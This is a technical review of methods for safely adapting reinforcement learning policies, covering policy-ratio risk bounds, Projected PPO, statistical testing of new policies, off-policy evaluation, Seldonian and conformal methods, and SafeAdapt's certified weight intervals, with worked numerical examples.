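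This version of the proof gives two further results. First, the limit may differ from step to step, and the total factor is then the product of the separate limits. If the new policy departs from the base policy only during the first five decisions, the factor is α^5, however long the episode lasts. Second, the condition on actions is stricter than safety requires. Suppose that two motor commands have exactly the same effect. A new policy could swap one for the other without any change in risk, even though the ratio might be enormous. A condition on the probabilities of the next state would allow the swap, but the engineers can check such a condition only if they know the dynamics. They always know the probabilities that their own policies give to actions. (The theorem also covers changed dynamics, provided that a similar ratio limit holds for them.)

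The maximum ratio is never below 1. The probabilities under each policy sum to 1, so if some actions become less likely, others must become more likely. At α = 1, the new policy is identical to the base policy and the bound is ε.

The ratio bound depends only on ε, α and T, all of which the engineers can obtain, whereas the guarantee for Constrained Policy Optimization includes a worst-case advantage M that they can't measure. The ratio bound also compares the new policy with the base policy they tested, rather than with the policy from the previous update.

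### Measuring the base policy's risk

The limit ε comes from test episodes, using the scenario approach, a method from optimization and control theory. In the general method, an engineer chooses a design that satisfies a constraint in each of N randomly sampled situations, called scenarios. If the problem is convex, a theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that the design violates the constraint in a new situation. This limit depends on N and the number of design variables, but not on the distribution of the situations.

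Cloete and colleagues treat each recorded episode as a scenario and give it a robustness score, which is zero or more only if the episode satisfies the safety property. For the robot that crosses a room, the score depends on its distances from the hazard and the goal. The "design" is a single number r, the highest threshold that all N scores reach, which is the lowest score in the record. With one variable, the general theorem guarantees that a new episode scores below r with probability at most ε, except with a failure probability of β = (1 − ε)^N. If every recorded episode was safe, r is at least zero and the result is the earlier formula for clean episodes, with the scores needed only for the proof.

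With N = 10,000 clean episodes and a failure probability of β = 10⁻⁷, the formula gives ε = 1 − (10⁻⁷)^(1/10,000), or about 0.0016. At the more usual 95 percent confidence (β = 0.05), the same episodes give about 0.0003. Making the failure probability 500,000 times smaller therefore makes the bound only about five times larger.

Real base policies sometimes fail. If k of the N episodes violated the property, the formula becomes

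β = Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i), for i from 0 to k

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of N. The right-hand side is the probability that a policy with a violation probability of exactly ε would show k violations or fewer. The engineers choose β and let a computer find ε. Statisticians know the result as the upper Clopper–Pearson limit.

In their experiment, Cloete and colleagues collected around 10,000 episodes, set β to 10⁻⁷ and obtained ε = 0.009. Under the formula, this corresponds to about 45 observed violations, or 0.45 percent of episodes. About half of the bound therefore allows for the chance that the sample contained unusually few violations.

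The formula assumes independent episodes from a policy that was fixed before the test. If the engineers test five candidates and keep the one with the best record, that record will probably overstate how well the policy performs. A mild version of this problem arises in the choice of T. The base policy had trained with up to 100 decisions per episode, but by the end it needed only about 14 on average. A lower T shrinks the factor α^T, but it also raises ε, because the property requires the robot to reach the goal in time and more slow episodes count as violations. Cloete and colleagues looked for the T that permits the largest α and chose 21. Searching through 100 possible lengths on the same recorded episodes could raise the failure probability to as much as 100 × 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁵. That is still negligible, but at 95 percent confidence the same search would need a correction.

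### Choosing α from a tolerated risk

The user decides how large a violation probability is acceptable. Setting ε × α^T equal to that tolerated risk and solving for α gives

α = (tolerated risk / ε)^(1/T)

For ε = 0.009, a tolerated risk of 0.1 and T = 21, the risk may grow by a factor of about 11.1. The limit on the ratio, α, is the 21st root of that factor, or about 1.12. In any state, the new policy may therefore make an action at most about 12 percent more likely than it was under the old policy. If the user tolerates a risk of only 0.02, α falls to about 1.04.

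The new policy can differ more from the base policy when the base policy has a better safety record. The table uses 10,000 test episodes, β = 10⁻⁷, T = 21 and a tolerated risk of 0.1, with α rounded down.

| Violations in the test | Observed rate | Bound ε | Largest permitted α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0016 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0038 | 1.16 |
| 45 | 0.45% | 0.0090 | 1.12 |

### The largest ratio between two Gaussians

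A robot's drive force can take infinitely many values, so nobody can check the ratio one action at a time. Cloete and colleagues assume that both policies are diagonal Gaussians. Each component of the action, such as the drive force or the turn, then comes from its own normal distribution, and a neural network sets the mean and standard deviation according to the state. For one component, let the base policy have mean m₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and let the new policy have m₁ and σ₁. The ratio of the two densities at action a is

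(σ₀/σ₁) × exp[(a − m₀)²/(2σ₀²) − (a − m₁)²/(2σ₁²)]

If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the second square outweighs the first far from the means, so the exponent is a parabola that opens downwards. Its peak is at

a* = (σ₀²m₁ − σ₁²m₀)/(σ₀² − σ₁²)

Putting a* back into the ratio gives the closed form

maximum ratio = (σ₀/σ₁) × exp[(m₁ − m₀)²/(2(σ₀² − σ₁²))]

For an action with several components, the maximum ratio is the product of their separate maxima.

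Suppose the new policy shifts the mean by 0.1 base standard deviations and cuts the standard deviation to 0.95 of its old value. The first factor is 1/0.95, or 1.0526, and the second is exp[0.01/(2 × 0.0975)], which is also about 1.0526. The maximum ratio is therefore about 1.108, and it occurs about one base standard deviation from the old mean, in the direction of the shift. Over 21 decisions the factor is about 8.6, which raises a base bound of 0.009 to 0.078. If the robot changes both its drive force and its turn by this much, the maximum ratio is 1.108², or about 1.23, and the bound rises to 0.67.

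If the new policy has the larger standard deviation, the parabola in the exponent opens upwards and the ratio has no maximum. With the same mean and a standard deviation only 5 percent larger, the density of an action ten base standard deviations from the mean is already about 100 times as high. If the standard deviations are equal, the exponent is a straight line in a, which rises without limit in one direction unless the means are equal too. To keep the ratio bounded, the new policy can therefore shift its mean only if it also becomes less random. Held and colleagues assumed equal variances when they calculated the overlap between two torque policies, so two policies with an overlap of 87 percent can still have an unbounded ratio. The need for a smaller standard deviation comes from the Gaussian's infinite tails and does not apply to a policy that chooses from a short list of actions.

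At α = 1.12, the mean of one component can move by at most about 0.11 base standard deviations. It moves this far when its standard deviation shrinks to about 0.945 of its old value and the other components do not change. A quantilizer with the same α could move the mean by 0.21, because it cuts off one tail instead of narrowing the whole curve. Restricting the new policy to Gaussians therefore roughly halves the possible shift. For comparison, a single TRPO update can move the mean by 0.14.

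These distances are relative to σ₀, so a more random base policy allows larger changes in actual force or turning speed. Cloete and colleagues deliberately trained a base policy that explored a fair amount while still satisfying the property in nearly every episode. These aims can conflict because random actions may cause violations, which raise ε and lower the permitted α.

### Enforcing the limit at every step

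Ordinary training does not keep the ratio below α, as PPO's clipping shows. Carey's experiments with quantilizers had a similar problem. Carey trained neural networks to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations in three simulated tasks, but the networks only approximated a quantilizer's distribution, and Taylor's guarantee covers only the exact distribution. In one task, a pinball game, an agent can get a high score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The networks earned more true reward in every task than agents trained to maximise the stated reward, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one.

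Cloete and colleagues separate the trained network from the policy that runs. At each decision, the network outputs a Gaussian that may exceed the limit. An optimization program then searches the Gaussians within the limit for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the network's output, and the robot draws its action from that one. This step is called a projection. If the network outputs mean m and standard deviation σ for a component, the program minimises the sum over components of

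−2 ln σ₁ + σ₁²/σ² + (m₁ − m)²/σ²

which is twice the KL divergence without its constant terms. It must satisfy σ₁ < σ₀ in every component and keep the sum over components of

ln(σ₀/σ₁) + (m₁ − m₀)²/(2(σ₀² − σ₁²))

at or below ln α. This second sum is the logarithm of the closed form, so the limit works like a budget that all the components share.

Suppose a single component has α = 1.12, and the network's output would move the mean by one base standard deviation and halve the spread. The projection moves the mean by only about 0.10 base standard deviations and reduces the standard deviation to about 0.93 of its old value. The robot then behaves almost as it did under the base policy, with its actions shifted slightly in the direction of the network's output.

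The objective and the permitted region are both convex as long as σ₁ is strictly below σ₀, which a small margin ensures. Every local minimum of a convex problem is also a global minimum, so a standard solver can reliably find the best permitted Gaussian. Cloete and colleagues timed the solver on 1,000 randomly generated problems for each number of action components. The average time grew in proportion to the number of components and stayed in the millisecond range, fast enough for many robots. If the solver fails, the robot can use the base policy, which always satisfies the limit.

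The theorem requires the limit to hold in every state. The robot solves the problem only in the states it visits, but this is enough because its policy is the network plus the solver, and the solver would apply the same limit in any other state.

The guarantee applies only if the policy stays random after training. Engineers often switch the randomness off then and let the robot take the mean action every time. A policy that always takes one exact value has an infinite ratio to any Gaussian, so the guarantee would no longer apply, even if the robot drove more smoothly.

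### Projected PPO

The projection works with any network that outputs Gaussians. Engineers can train a fast policy in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, and project it when they move it to the real robot. But such a network has learned nothing about how its actions will change under projection. Cloete and colleagues therefore also developed Projected PPO, which trains the network through the projection. It takes the base policy, α and T as inputs and runs as follows:

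1. Train a critic, a second network that predicts future reward, on episodes of the base policy. The policy itself stays fixed during this step.
2. Copy the base policy's weights into the network that will learn the new task.
3. Begin a training round, and repeat steps 4 to 8 in every round.
4. Run episodes with the projected policy, and record the probabilities from which it drew its actions.
5. For each decision, add up the rewards from that point to the end of the episode.
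6. Use the critic to estimate the advantage of each action, which here is the extra reward compared with what the projected policy would normally earn from that state.
7. Adjust the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, within the clipping range.
8. Retrain the critic to predict the sums from step 5.

Projected PPO differs from ordinary PPO mainly in step 7. Ordinary PPO divides the updated network's probability of an action by the previous network's probability, while Projected PPO divides it by the projected policy's probability, because the projected policy chose the recorded actions. Clipping works as in ordinary PPO, and the experiment used a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

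Clipping only discourages the network from drifting so far that the projection would undo most of what it learned. The research on PPO found that clipping cannot strictly prevent this drift, but the drift affects only the quality of the learning, because the projection still limits the robot's actions. In the experiments, networks trained through the projection kept a better distance from the hazard at large α than a network projected only after training.

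### One confidence statement for every policy

The biggest advantage of the ratio bound is that only the test of the base policy depends on chance. That test gives a correct ε with probability at least 1 − β. If ε is correct, the rest of the argument is arithmetic and holds for every policy within the limit at the same time. Projected PPO ran for 30,000 decisions in batches of 128, or about 234 updates, and the failure probability of 10⁻⁷ covers all the resulting policies together. When each update has a separate guarantee, as in the work of Mestres and colleagues, the overall confidence falls as updates accumulate.

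For the same reason, the bound holds however the training algorithm selects its policies, provided that the projection works and the dynamics and starting states are unchanged. The algorithm may reuse the base policy's test episodes, estimate the advantages badly or contain a programming error in step 7.

The bound also applies to any property that an observer can judge from a recorded trajectory. Cloete and colleagues express such properties in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "avoid the hazard until the goal is reached". The engineers don't need to tell the training algorithm where the hazard is. If they later decide that the robot should also stay off the carpet, they can count how often the base policy crossed it in the old episodes and multiply the resulting bound by the same α^T. This adds one more failure probability β.

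However, the bound limits the risk of each episode separately, and training takes many episodes. With a limit of 0.1 per episode, the theorem permits an expected 100 violations in 1,000 episodes. The run of 30,000 decisions, with at most 21 per episode, contained more than 1,400 episodes. At α = 1.12, the theorem would permit almost 140 expected violations in that run, although the violation rates measured in the tests were well below the bound. Reducing α lowers this total, but even at α = 1, where the new policy is the same as the old, a base bound of 0.009 permits about 13 expected violations in 1,400 episodes.

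Engineers who want at most one expected violation in 1,000 training episodes need a much safer base policy. At α = 1.12 and T = 21, they would have to show that its violation probability is at most about 0.00009. With β = 10⁻⁷, showing this would take about 174,000 test episodes without a violation.

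## Testing the new policy after the update

Over 21 decisions at α = 1.12, the ratio bound multiplies the base policy's risk by almost 11, even if the new policy is safer. Engineers can avoid this increase by running the new policy and counting its violations. The resulting posterior bound requires no assumption about how the policy changed, so the new policy can be a different neural network, a handwritten program, or the old network with its randomness switched off. Switching off the randomness makes the ratio bound infinite.

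A direct test also covers changes outside the policy, such as a polished floor or a moved hazard, because the test episodes take place in the changed environment. Long episodes do not weaken the bound, because T does not appear in the formula. The bound holds only if the policy stays fixed, the episodes are independent and resemble later use, and someone notices every violation. Cloete and colleagues also tested their adapted policies this way.

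### The cost of a direct test

To claim a violation probability of at most ε = 0.001 with a failure probability of (1 − ε)^N = 0.001, the engineers need

N = ln(0.001)/ln(0.999) ≈ 6,905

clean episodes. At one minute per episode, the test takes nearly five days.

A policy that meets the claim can still fail this test. If its violation probability is 0.0001, a tenth of what the claim allows, it has only a 50 percent chance of completing 6,905 episodes without a violation. The engineers can decide beforehand to allow a few violations, but then they need more episodes.

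| Violations allowed | Episodes needed (approx.) | Chance that a policy with a violation probability of 0.0001 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,905 | 50% |
| 1 | 9,230 | 76% |
| 2 | 11,230 | 90% |
| 3 | 13,060 | 96% |

Suppose the engineers deploy 100 successive policies and test each one. With a failure probability of 0.001 per test, the union bound, which adds the separate probabilities, gives a total of 0.1. To keep the total at 0.001, each test needs a failure probability of 0.00001, which takes about 11,500 clean episodes. This requirement is a hundred times stricter, but each test needs only two thirds more episodes because their number, N, depends on the logarithm of the failure probability. All 100 tests take about 1.15 million episodes, or more than two years at one minute each.

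At α = 1.12 and T = 21, the engineers would need about 75,000 clean episodes of the base policy to make the same claim with the ratio bound. Those episodes cover every policy within the limit, so the ratio bound takes fewer episodes in total than separate tests of nine or more policies. But if the engineers train in a simulator and will use only the final policy outside it, they need just one test of 6,905 episodes.

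### Stopping a test early

Engineers can stop a test that allows no violations as soon as one occurs, so a policy with a violation probability of 1 percent fails after 100 episodes on average. But engineers can't restart the count after each violation and wait for a clean run, because even this policy would eventually complete 6,905 clean episodes in a row.

With a sequential test, which statisticians call anytime-valid, the engineers can continue testing after a violation. They keep a score that starts at 1. Each clean episode multiplies it by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each violation multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1. Each factor is the probability of that outcome if the violation probability is 0.0001, divided by its probability if the violation probability is 0.001. If the true violation probability is 0.001 or more, the score does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality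 the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.001. The engineers can therefore check the score after every episode and accept the policy once it reaches 1,000.

A run with no violations now takes about 7,670 episodes instead of 6,905, and each violation adds about 2,560. A policy with a violation probability of 0.0001 will eventually pass, after an average of about 10,300 episodes, about a fifth fewer than the 13,060 in the fixed test that permits three violations. Such a policy fails the fixed test 4 percent of the time. The engineers can also stop testing a bad policy at any point without weakening the guarantee.

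The number of updates need not be fixed in advance either. If test j has a failure probability of 0.001/(j(j + 1)), the total failure probability stays below 0.001 however many tests follow. The first test then requires about 7,600 clean episodes and the hundredth about 16,100.

### Reweighting the old record

The engineers may already have thousands of episodes from the base policy. Off-policy evaluation uses these episodes to estimate how a different policy would perform, without running it. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) added a confidence bound, which earlier estimates of this kind lacked.

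The method, importance sampling, gives each old episode a weight:

w = π₁(a₀ | s₀)/π₀(a₀ | s₀) × π₁(a₁ | s₁)/π₀(a₁ | s₁) × …

with one policy ratio for each decision. The starting distribution and the dynamics cancel, just as they do in the proof of the ratio bound. If every episode has a result R, the average of w × R over the old episodes is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's average result. For example, suppose the robot turned into the hazard at the bend in 10 of 1,000 old episodes. The new policy is twice as likely to turn there, so each of those episodes has a weight of 2. With R = 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated violation probability is 10 × 2/1,000 = 0.02.

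If the old record contains no violations, this estimate is zero for every new policy, however unsafe. An upper bound on the risk then depends on the largest weight an unseen violation could have, which brings back the factor α^T. Engineers can avoid relying on that maximum weight by setting R = 1 for safe episodes and computing a lower bound on their probability. The average omits trajectories that the base policy never produces, but this errs on the safe side because it can only lower the estimate.

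The weights average 1, but because they are products, their variance can grow exponentially with episode length. Suppose a Gaussian policy keeps its standard deviation and shifts its mean by m standard deviations in every state. The average squared weight is then exp(m²T). Dividing the number of old episodes by this figure gives a rough effective sample size, the number of episodes from the new policy that would be about as informative. For 10,000 old episodes, the effective sample sizes are:

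| Shift of the mean | T = 21 | T = 50 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 8,100 | 6,100 | 3,700 |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 2,700 | 440 | 19 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 52 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) reports such a collapse in its experiments at T = 50, where the old and new policies had little overlap.

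Reweighting can still handle some policies that the ratio bound cannot. For every shift in the table, the standard deviation stays the same, so the maximum ratio is infinite, but the variance of the weights is finite. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) limits the variance instead, on the grounds that requiring a finite maximum ratio is often too restrictive.

### Choosing a candidate and testing it

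Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned the confidence bound into an algorithm that searches for a better policy. The user sets the lowest acceptable average result and the probability δ with which the algorithm may return a policy below it. The algorithm cannot use the same episodes for the search and the final test, because a search may try thousands of candidates and each one adds to the chance of a wrong acceptance. It therefore divides the old episodes:

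1. Put one fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. For each candidate policy, use the training set to estimate the average result and to predict the lower bound that the test set would give.
3. Choose the candidate with the best estimated result among those with an acceptable predicted bound. If there are none, choose the one with the highest predicted bound.
4. Compute the lower bound for that single candidate from the test set.
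5. If the bound is high enough, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

With few episodes, the search tends to pick a candidate that looks excellent on the training set but fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the candidate with the base policy and using cross-validation to decide how much of each to include.

For the final test they compare three bounds. The strictest cuts every weighted result above a threshold c down to c, which can only lower the average. It then subtracts

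7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) + s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n)

where n is the number of test episodes and s is the standard deviation of the truncated results. This bound requires no assumption about the shape of their distribution. The alternatives, a t-test and a bootstrap (which resamples the data), need less data but are only approximate.

One experiment used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With δ = 5 percent, the strict bound allowed a safe improvement after 900 old episodes, or 400 with cross-validation. With 50 episodes, it never allowed a change. With 5,000 episodes, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. When the algorithm ran repeatedly and collected new episodes with its improved policies, it accepted a bad policy in fewer than 0.6 percent of cases.

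These figures are encouraging, but they concern average reward, and showing that violations are rare takes far more data. Suppose the engineers want to show that at least 99.9 percent of episodes are safe, with δ = 0.001. Even if the new policy is identical to the old one, the first term of the margin alone requires about 17,700 episodes without a violation. If the new policy shifts its mean by 0.1 standard deviations at T = 21, the second term requires about 3.5 million, compared with 6,905 for a direct test. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) finds that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and reports that practitioners use normal approximations instead. These are risky for rare violations because a few heavily weighted episodes can dominate the estimate.

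The failure probability also accumulates when the algorithm runs repeatedly. The original paper put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. At δ = 5 percent, this bound reaches 100 percent after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. The repeated experiments also reused earlier test episodes, so even the strict bound was fully valid only until the first change of policy.

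### Seldonian algorithms and an insulin experiment

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) extended this approach beyond average reward. In its Seldonian framework, the user supplies a probability δ and a measure g of undesirable behaviour, where a positive value is unacceptable. A Seldonian algorithm returns an unacceptable solution with probability at most δ, whatever the data are like. It usually again separates candidate selection from a safety test, and may return no solution. The user only has to recognise bad outcomes, for instance by scoring an episode −1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise.

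Their reinforcement learning example avoids the product of ratios. Its task is to choose insulin doses before meals for a person with type 1 diabetes. The dose is

(blood glucose − target)/CF + carbohydrates in the meal/CR

where CF and CR are settings that a physician must tune for each patient. An episode is one day. Each morning the program draws a pair of settings at random and keeps it all day. A new solution changes the distribution from which it draws the pair, so each day's weight contains one ratio instead of one per dose. The weights no longer grow with the length of the episode. However, the old data must include many different settings, and the method can only favour settings that the patient has effectively already tried.

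The algorithm also departs from the usual data split. It tests a short list of candidate distributions, all on the same data, and applies a union bound to the results. Thomas and colleagues call it "quasi-Seldonian" because it relies on a t-test.

The algorithm was tested on a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials of such treatments. The constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more prevalent than under the initial settings. Over 200 trials, the algorithm never broke this constraint, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A comparison algorithm without the constraint often made low blood sugar more prevalent, even though its reward function penalised it. For a given amount of data, 200 trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Because the constraint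 is relative to the initial settings, a patient whose initial treatment often caused low blood sugar could still have it just as often under the new one.

### Calibrating the limit from data

Off-policy tests accept or reject a finished policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the old data to decide how far the new policy may depart from a safe one. Conformal methods set a threshold from calibration data so that, on average, the error on a new case stays within a limit, without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution.

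The method takes a safe policy π₀ and an optimised policy π₁, which may come from any training process. It restricts π₁ with a cap c by taking the smaller of π₁(a) and cπ₀(a) for each action, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. For example, suppose a robot has two actions and chooses the one that turns it into a hazard with probability 0.01 under π₀ and 0.35 under π₁. With c = 2, the hazardous action gets 0.02 and the other gets 0.65, which sum to 0.67. After rescaling, the robot turns into the hazard with probability of about 0.03. This is about 3 times its probability under π₀, so the maximum policy ratio can exceed c.

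Calibration starts at a very small cap, where the restricted policy equals the safe one. The program raises the cap in steps, each time reweighting the losses in the old data and adding an allowance for the worst loss that the next action could bring. It stops when the total exceeds the user's tolerance and keeps the last cap that passed. This method can allow a large departure from the safe policy if the actions that became more likely were harmless in the data, whereas the ratio bound must hold even if all of those actions are dangerous.

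For losses between 0 and B, the guarantee is

expected loss ≤ tolerance + max(tolerance, B − tolerance) × instability

where instability is the expected relative change in the cap when one calibration example is replaced by another. With a tolerance of 0.2, B = 1 and an instability of 0.05, the limit is 0.24. The theorem assumes that the safe policy's true risk is within the tolerance, that the distribution of situations stays the same and that no policy takes an action to which another gives zero probability. It also assumes exact weights, which Prinster and colleagues approximate in practice because exact ones take too long to compute.

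This guarantee averages over the calibration data as well as over future cases. An unlucky calibration sample can therefore produce a policy whose risk exceeds the limit, and the guarantee includes no separate confidence level for how often this happens. Because the guarantee is weaker, it needs fewer examples. For an unchanged safe policy, 999 clean examples are enough for an average risk of 0.001, compared with 6,905 if the engineers also want 99.9 percent confidence.

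In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic molecular design problem. Without control, more than 80 percent of its proposals soon broke the constraints. The method kept the violation rate near the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 0.6 even gave slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. On three data-selection tasks, the method met a tolerance of 0.2. These results are good for experiments where a failure only wastes one attempt, but they don't show how the method would perform at a tolerance of 0.001.

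The theorem also does not directly cover a robot's episode, because it concerns one action per situation. That action can be a whole sequence of text. A language model can discard a sequence before anyone uses it, but a robot cannot undo a path it has already driven.

### Running a policy that nobody has certified

The main objection to posterior bounds is that they require either running an uncertified policy or having enough relevant old data, which is often unrealistic for long episodes. Stopping at the first violation limits each tested policy to one violation. That may be acceptable if the violation is a robot bumping into a padded wall, but not if it is a car hitting a pedestrian.

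Testing in a simulator can keep most of the failures off the real robot. A simulated test of 6,905 episodes may take only minutes, but its bound applies to the simulator's dynamics, not the real robot's. Simulated tests are therefore better for rejecting bad policies than for certifying good ones.

Engineers can also introduce the policy gradually. Suppose a fleet of robots runs the new policy in a randomly chosen 0.1 percent of episodes and the base policy in the rest. Even if the new policy always fails, it adds at most 0.001 to the fleet's violation probability. After the new policy completes 100 episodes without a violation, its violation probability is at most 6.7 percent with 99.9 percent confidence, so its share can rise to 1.5 percent under the same limit on added risk. After 1,000 such episodes, the share can rise to about 14.5 percent. The fleet would complete the full test in about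 200,000 episodes, compared with 6.9 million at the initial share. The engineers draw three conclusions, each with 99.9 percent confidence, so the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 0.003.

If the new policy fails a test, the robot can return to the base policy. Switching back between episodes is well supported, as long as the environment has not changed since the base policy proved safe in it. Switching back mid-episode is less certain, because the new policy may have brought the robot into a state that the base policy rarely reached.

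A limit on the policy ratio can make the test itself safer. In the example with α = 1.12, the new policy's risk is at most 0.1 per episode from the first run. If the policy then completes 6,905 episodes without a violation, the engineers can lower that bound to 0.001.

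## Certifying a region of policy parameters in advance

The ratio bound and the direct test both depend on recorded episodes. SafeAdapt, the method of Anisimov and colleagues, instead constrains the weights of the policy's neural network. Before adaptation, it finds a range for each weight such that every network within those ranges acts safely on the source task. Later training can use any reward and any data, as long as each weight stays within its range. This guarantee has no failure probability and does not weaken over long episodes.

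### From penalties to hard limits

SafeAdapt grew out of research on forgetting. When a network trains on a second task, the training also changes weights that mattered for the first, and the network can abruptly lose what it had learned. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced a widely used remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It estimates how strongly the first task depends on each weight and makes the important weights costly to move. According to the review *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), EWC adds this penalty to the second task's loss:

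(λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the weight's value after the first task, θᵢ is its current value, Fᵢ is its importance (the Fisher information) and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. With λ = 5,000, as Anisimov and colleagues used, moving a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.25 if its importance is 0.01 and 0.0025 if its importance is 0.0001.

In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on two image-recognition benchmarks and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and only slightly slows learning of the new task. But a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty. The importance values are also averages over sampled states, so a dangerous state that the base policy rarely visited has little influence on them.

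A hard limit on each weight avoids both problems. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) defined a safe set of weights, within which a network's output stays in a safe region for every input in a given set. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) gave each weight an interval and kept later training inside it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) turned these ideas into the framework that SafeAdapt uses. It defines a locally invariant domain as a connected region around the trained weights in which every network keeps its expected loss on the old task below a limit. The trained network alone is such a domain, but it leaves no room for learning, so the method searches for the largest domain it can verify.

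The guarantee covers every point in the region, so it holds for any training algorithm and even for maliciously chosen data. To preserve several earlier tasks, the network can stay in the overlap of their regions. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest using the method for medical devices, because the US Food and Drug Administration allows pre-planned model updates only if the manufacturer can show beforehand that they are safe.

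Their own guarantee still has a confidence level because they estimate the loss from a sample. With 10,000 examples and a failure probability of 0.001, the margin for sampling error is about 1.9 percentage points. That may be acceptable for an image classifier, but it is far too large for an accident rate of 1 in 1,000. SafeAdapt removes the margin by checking every dangerous state.

### Listing the safe actions

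SafeAdapt has three phases:

1. List the safe actions in every safety-critical state of the source task.
2. Find the largest box of weights in which every network provably prefers a safe action in all those states.
3. Train on the downstream task, and move any weight that leaves the box back to the nearest edge after each step.

For the first phase, the engineers supply an unsafety labelling function, which marks an action as unsafe if there is any chance that the next state will be unsafe. On Frozen Lake, it marks a step towards an adjacent hole as unsafe. A program applies the function to every state and records the safe actions wherever at least one action is unsafe.

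The list has to cover all critical states, including those the base policy never visited, because the new policy may take a different route. If the list is complete, an agent that starts in a safe state takes a safe action, which always leads to another safe state, where the same argument applies. The agent therefore never enters an unsafe state, however long the episode lasts and whichever safe state it starts in. The engineers do not need to know how likely each next state is, only which actions could lead directly to an unsafe one.

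The argument requires at least one safe action in every critical state. Even a simple lake may not meet this requirement. If the ice is slippery and any step may veer 90 degrees to either side, a square with two holes next to it has no safe action, and SafeAdapt can't certify any policy.

### Checking infinitely many networks at once

The second phase has to verify infinitely many networks in a box, so it uses interval bound propagation, which passes ranges instead of single numbers through the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used it with fixed weights and a varying input to protect image classifiers against small changes to the image. SafeAdapt instead fixes the input state and lets the weights vary.

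Take a network with two adjustable weights and an input of 1. The first weight, w₁, produces a hidden value h = w₁. The unsafe action's score is h, and the safe action's score is w₂ × h. After training, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, so the scores are 1 and 2 and the agent picks the safe action. Now let w₁ range from 0.9 to 1.1 and w₂ from 1.8 to 2.2:

- The hidden value h lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and so does the unsafe action's score.
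- The safe action's score lies between 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.62 and 2.2 × 1.1 = 2.42.

The lowest possible safe score, 1.62, is above the highest possible unsafe score, 1.1. Every network in the box therefore picks the safe action.

Suppose we widen the ranges to 0.7–1.3 for w₁ and 1.6–2.4 for w₂. The unsafe score now lies between 0.7 and 1.3 and the safe score between 1.12 and 3.12. These ranges overlap, so the check fails. But every network in the wider box is safe, because the safe score is always at least 1.6 times the unsafe one. The check fails because it compares the safe score at h = 0.7 with the unsafe score at h = 1.3, although no single network produces both values. Interval bound propagation can therefore reject a box that is safe, though it never accepts an unsafe one.

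Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate that the check takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally. They use a matrix formula that is fast but slightly less precise than the calculation above. For the narrower box, it gives a lowest safe score of 1.58 instead of 1.62.

### Why 0.75 is enough for three safe actions

Enlarging the box gradually requires a measure of safety that changes smoothly with the weights. The top action is either safe or unsafe, with nothing in between, so Anisimov and colleagues use the total probability of all safe actions instead. They calculate it for the worst case, with every safe action at its lowest score and every unsafe action at its highest.

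Let M be the number of safe actions in a state, and suppose their total probability is above M/(1 + M). Their average probability is then above 1/(1 + M), so at least one safe action has a probability above that value. The unsafe actions have a total probability below 1/(1 + M), so each of them is less probable than that safe action. The most probable action must therefore be safe.

On a grid with four moves, a critical state has at most three safe actions, so the threshold for their total probability is 0.75. Above it, at least one safe action has a probability above 0.25, while the unsafe ones together have less than 0.25. A lower threshold would not be enough. If three safe actions totaled 0.70, split evenly, each would have about 0.23, and the one unsafe action, with 0.30, would be the most probable.

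Many policies are safe without meeting the threshold. In one of Anisimov and colleagues' examples, a state has one safe action with probability 0.25 and four unsafe ones with 0.1875 each. The agent picks the safe action, but its probability is below the required 0.5. To fix this, they adjust the temperature, a number that divides all the scores before the program converts them to probabilities. A temperature below 1 increases the top action's lead without changing which action is on top. A temperature of 0.1 raises the safe action's probability to about 0.82.

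### Growing the box and training inside it

The program now looks for the half-widths r₁, r₂, … of the weight ranges that maximise

ln r₁ + ln r₂ + …

while the worst-case probability of a safe action stays at or above the threshold. Maximising this sum also maximises the volume of the box. The program alternates between widening the ranges and raising a penalty if the safety condition fails. This search can end slightly outside the permitted region, so the program checks the final box separately.
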